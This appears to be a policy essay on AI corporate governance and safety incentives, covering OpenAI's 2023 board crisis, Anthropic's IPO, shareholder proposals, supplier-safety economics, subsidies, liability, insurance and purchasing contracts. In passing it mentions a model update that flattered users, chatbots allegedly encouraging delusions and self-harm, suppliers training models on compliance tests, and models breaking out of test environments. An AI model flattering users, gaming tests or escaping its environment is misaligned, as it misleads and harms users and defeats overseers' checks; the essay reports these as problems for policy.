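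The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" for the way market pressure makes companies shed their social commitments. Most remedies take power away from shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that in AI companies the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and partners who have a large stake in future profits and whom the company can't replace.

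Google has no ordinary vote on its Class N shares in Anthropic, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a target, Google could have more influence over the next delay than all the public shareholders together. The $42 billion of Broadcom notes pay for chips and carry 9% compound interest. If Anthropic drew the full amount, it would owe about $3.8 billion in interest for the first year, whether or not it released anything.

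The best test of these arguments came at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no power to remove the directors. But Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had opposed him left the board.

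The board had complete legal power, but it lasted less than a week, as Weiss and the Harvard article would predict. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, draw a different lesson, that directors who answer to nobody can do too much as well as too little. OpenAI's board nearly destroyed the company, and the safety-minded researchers it might have relied on left afterwards, some to start competitors.

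Fried and Reiter compare this with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it gave an independent board the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, and then let the Israeli licensee sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board had wanted. They know of only three companies that have given such guardians power over investors, the third being Anthropic, which is too few to show how often the arrangement fails.

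Both readings fit the facts of 2023, but the case is weaker evidence about delaying a release than people often assume. The directors removed a popular chief executive without warning and did not name a model they wanted to stop. Staff with shares can favour caution too, and they might have accepted a six-week delay based on a failed test. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 set off no comparable revolt and may have kept some researchers from leaving.

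A board that wants to be able to delay a release should get the agreement of staff and partners in advance. Researchers can supply evidence to persuade the staff and draft contract terms for the partners. A funding contract could provide that "each revenue target moves back by one day for every day of delay ordered by the safety committee". A company could abuse this clause by calling every late product a safety delay, so the contract should also require a record of the failed test.

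Weiss also worries that unusual structures put off the investors and staff that careful companies need. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public purpose could make some investors value it less. Anthropic's offering five months later still set a record, beating the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price, as Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported. An unusual structure doesn't stop a leading company from raising money, but the price might have been higher without it, and a start-up that investors want less may have to give up more.

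### What ordinary shareholders can do

Shareholders of a listed company can put a proposal to its annual meeting, ask for information or sell their shares. Under the federal rule that applied in 2025, someone who had owned $25,000 of shares for a year could submit a proposal of up to 500 words. Most of these votes are advisory, but managers dislike having a large minority vote against them. At Apple, where no founder controls the vote, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI won about 37.5% support in February 2024.

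Founder control makes the published percentages misleading. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta. If three quarters of the other votes supported a proposal he opposed, the published result would be about 29%, which looks like a clear defeat. Dividing the published figure by the share of votes the founder doesn't control gives the share of outside votes in favour. At Anthropic, a result of 30% would mean about 60% of Class A votes were in favour. Support among outsiders would be somewhat higher, because each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares.

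Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust in court. Sharma reports that they must have held at least 10% of the voting shares outside the trust for a year, and must keep them until the case ends. If those shares were only half of the company, 10% of them would have cost about $75 billion at the offering price. Investors who first bought shares in the November offering will not have held them for a year until November 2027.

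The most useful proposals ask for specific facts, so that a company can't answer by describing its committees. A researcher could draft one that reads, "For each frontier model, report the planned and actual release dates, the safety tests planned and completed, and any test the model failed." If the proposal only asked for a report on AI governance, the company could respond by republishing its principles.

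Selling shares has less effect, because another investor buys them and the company neither gains nor loses money. A sale can hurt the company if it lowers the price just before new shares are issued, or if it worries staff whose pay depends on the price. Even a university with $100 million in Anthropic would own less than 0.01% of the company. Hart and Zingales argue that because their stakes are so small, such shareholders seldom feel responsible for what a company does, and take the more profitable choice even if they would prefer the company to behave better. A fund that plans to sell over safety concerns will have more influence if it first tells the company which disclosure would persuade it to keep its shares.

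### When the supplier doesn't pay for its model's mistakes

Many people use a frontier model through another firm's product. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one supplier that sells several competing firms access to its AI, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation and the supplier does not. The economic model covers everyday mistakes like this and excludes catastrophes.

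The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the supplier over a fee, adds safety training of its own and chooses how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

c = a + b ÷ N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the remaining mistakes are, N is the amount of useful safety data and β is how quickly more data reduces their cost. If β is 0.5, a firm has to quadruple its data to halve the cost of those mistakes. A firm's own data suits its business better than the supplier's does, so the supplier's n examples count only as (n + 1)^ρ. If ρ is 0.5, 9,999 of the supplier's examples are worth 100 of the firm's, but they help every firm.

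Competition makes the agencies careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that two agencies sell similar holidays, and that each has a unit cost of half the highest price any customer would pay. Extra safety training costs an agency $90 million and lowers its unit cost by a tenth. Setting fees aside, Tsoy's profit formula gives these results in millions of dollars:

| | B adds no training | B adds training |
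|---|---|---|
| **A adds no training** | A 319, B 319 | A 278, B 344 |
| **A adds training** | A 344, B 278 | A 296, B 296 |

Each agency earns more if it trains, whether or not the other does, so both train, and each makes $296 million instead of the $319 million it would if neither did. In a reversal of the race between frontier companies, the agencies spend more on safety than is best for their joint profits, because a safer chatbot takes business from the rival.

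The supplier may spend too little on safety because it gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. Suppose that more training would cost it $100 million and add $150 million to the agencies' profits. If bargaining gives the supplier half of that gain, it gets only $75 million and forgoes the extra training, although the industry would be $50 million better off with it. Whoever bears the cost of mistakes needs a way to pay the company that can prevent them most cheaply.

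Tsoy finds that a legal minimum raises spending on safety whether it applies to the supplier or to the firms. A strict minimum lowers their profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or make the supplier leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one supplier and one firm, weak rules could reduce safety spending. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and bargaining. Before relying on either result, a regulator should find out how many firms compete in the market it wants to regulate.

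Researchers have to turn a legal minimum into a number, such as no more than one wrong answer in 1,000 questions about bookings. A supplier can meet this standard by training its model on the test, so the questions need to be kept hidden and changed regularly. Tsoy's result gives no reason to think that travel agencies would pay to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt strangers.

### Subsidies for safety

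A government could instead make it cheaper for companies to be cautious. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. They calculate the effect of making computing power cheaper or more expensive for some or all developers.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The effects of smaller subsidies are harder to predict. Helping a developer that is much more cautious or much more productive than its rivals usually reduces the danger, but helping one that is only somewhat more cautious or productive often increases it. A modest subsidy can help the recipient catch up with a competitor, and both may then spend more on performance. Raising the price of computing power for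 everyone helps only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety.

That result is a problem for anyone who wants to reward the more careful of two similar companies. Governments would have to judge how much more careful it is, and every applicant would claim to be the more careful one. Researchers could help by comparing the companies' records, such as how often each has delayed releasing a model after a failed test.

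A subsidy for safety spending can also go to work that companies already do, or to work that isn't about safety. If the government paid 30% of all safety spending, a company that already spent $1 billion would collect $300 million without doing anything new. Paying only for spending above last year's level avoids most of that waste, but the company may then relabel product testing as "safety" to raise the total. The government therefore needs a fixed list of work that qualifies and an auditor who understands that work.

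### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it directly reduces the hazard externality. In Gan's scenario, perfect liability would more than halve the chance of catastrophe. Real liability is far from perfect, because courts need proof of who caused the harm and can't collect more than a company has.

The largest current cases concern harm to individual users. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

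Because the states' case rests partly on how OpenAI described its product, a company could respond by promising less and adding warnings, without changing the model. To get a safer model, plaintiffs have to show that the company could have built one. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is a good example of the evidence they need, because OpenAI admitted overruling its testers' doubts and a rival already had the kind of test OpenAI lacked.

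Researchers can also help courts decide what caused an injury. Suppose that three in 1,000 vulnerable users had a crisis while using one version of a chatbot, compared with one in 1,000 similar users of another version. If nothing else differed, two thirds of the crises in the first group would be due to the difference between the versions. Companies have the records needed for this comparison but seldom publish them, so an expert should ask the court for them early.

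It is still unclear whether liability affects how soon a company releases a model. Finding out would require comparing how long companies test their models before and after a large judgment, both at the company that lost and at its rivals. Confidential settlements would make this harder. Which company is liable for everyday mistakes may also matter less than lawyers expect. Tsoy's results stay much the same when the supplier is liable, presumably because fees adjust.

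### Insurance

Insurance can turn a possible future loss into a yearly expense. To cover a 1% chance of paying out $100 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $1 billion. If another month of testing removed that risk, the insurer could drop the charge, and the savings would make up for the $1 billion in sales that the company lost by waiting.

Insurance rewards caution only if the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. Otherwise both pay the same premium, and the careful company saves nothing by testing. Insurers usually learn the difference from past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Even if several companies operated for a combined 100 years without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per company per year, at 95% confidence. Researchers could give insurers data on smaller failures, such as how often a model breaks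 out of its test environment and how long staff take to stop it.

So far, insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. US nuclear operators have to buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident through an industry pool, and a government could require something similar of AI companies. The requirement should specify what the insurance must cover. Otherwise, a company could buy a small policy that excludes the worst accidents and call itself insured.

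### Purchasing rules

Buyers can ask for safety evidence without waiting for a law or an accident. If enough of them do, a company gains fewer customers by releasing early, and the contest effect shrinks. Sharma advises businesses to negotiate a right to have faults fixed, a way out of the contract, and advance notice of any material change to a protection the supplier has promised.

A usable contract clause might read: "The supplier will give 30 days' notice before weakening any safeguard in Schedule A, and the customer may then leave without penalty." A researcher can write Schedule A, which lists the safeguards and the tests that show they work. A supplier can get around the clause by listing only safeguards it never meant to change, or by sending results from a different version of the model. The contract should name the version and let an outside tester choose the tests.

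In 2026 the US government used its buying power against a company's restraint. Nolan reports that President Trump said in February that he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, in the dispute over surveillance and weapons. A federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that refusing a government's request is bad for business. Because buyers can use contracts to punish caution as well as reward it, supporters of purchasing rules should specify which kinds of caution buyers ought to reward.

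There is little evidence about private buyers. To judge whether their contracts affect releases, a researcher would need to know how many large customers have a contractual right to leave over safety concerns, how much revenue comes from those customers, and whether a supplier has ever held back a model to keep one. A business association could collect the first two figures from its members in confidence.
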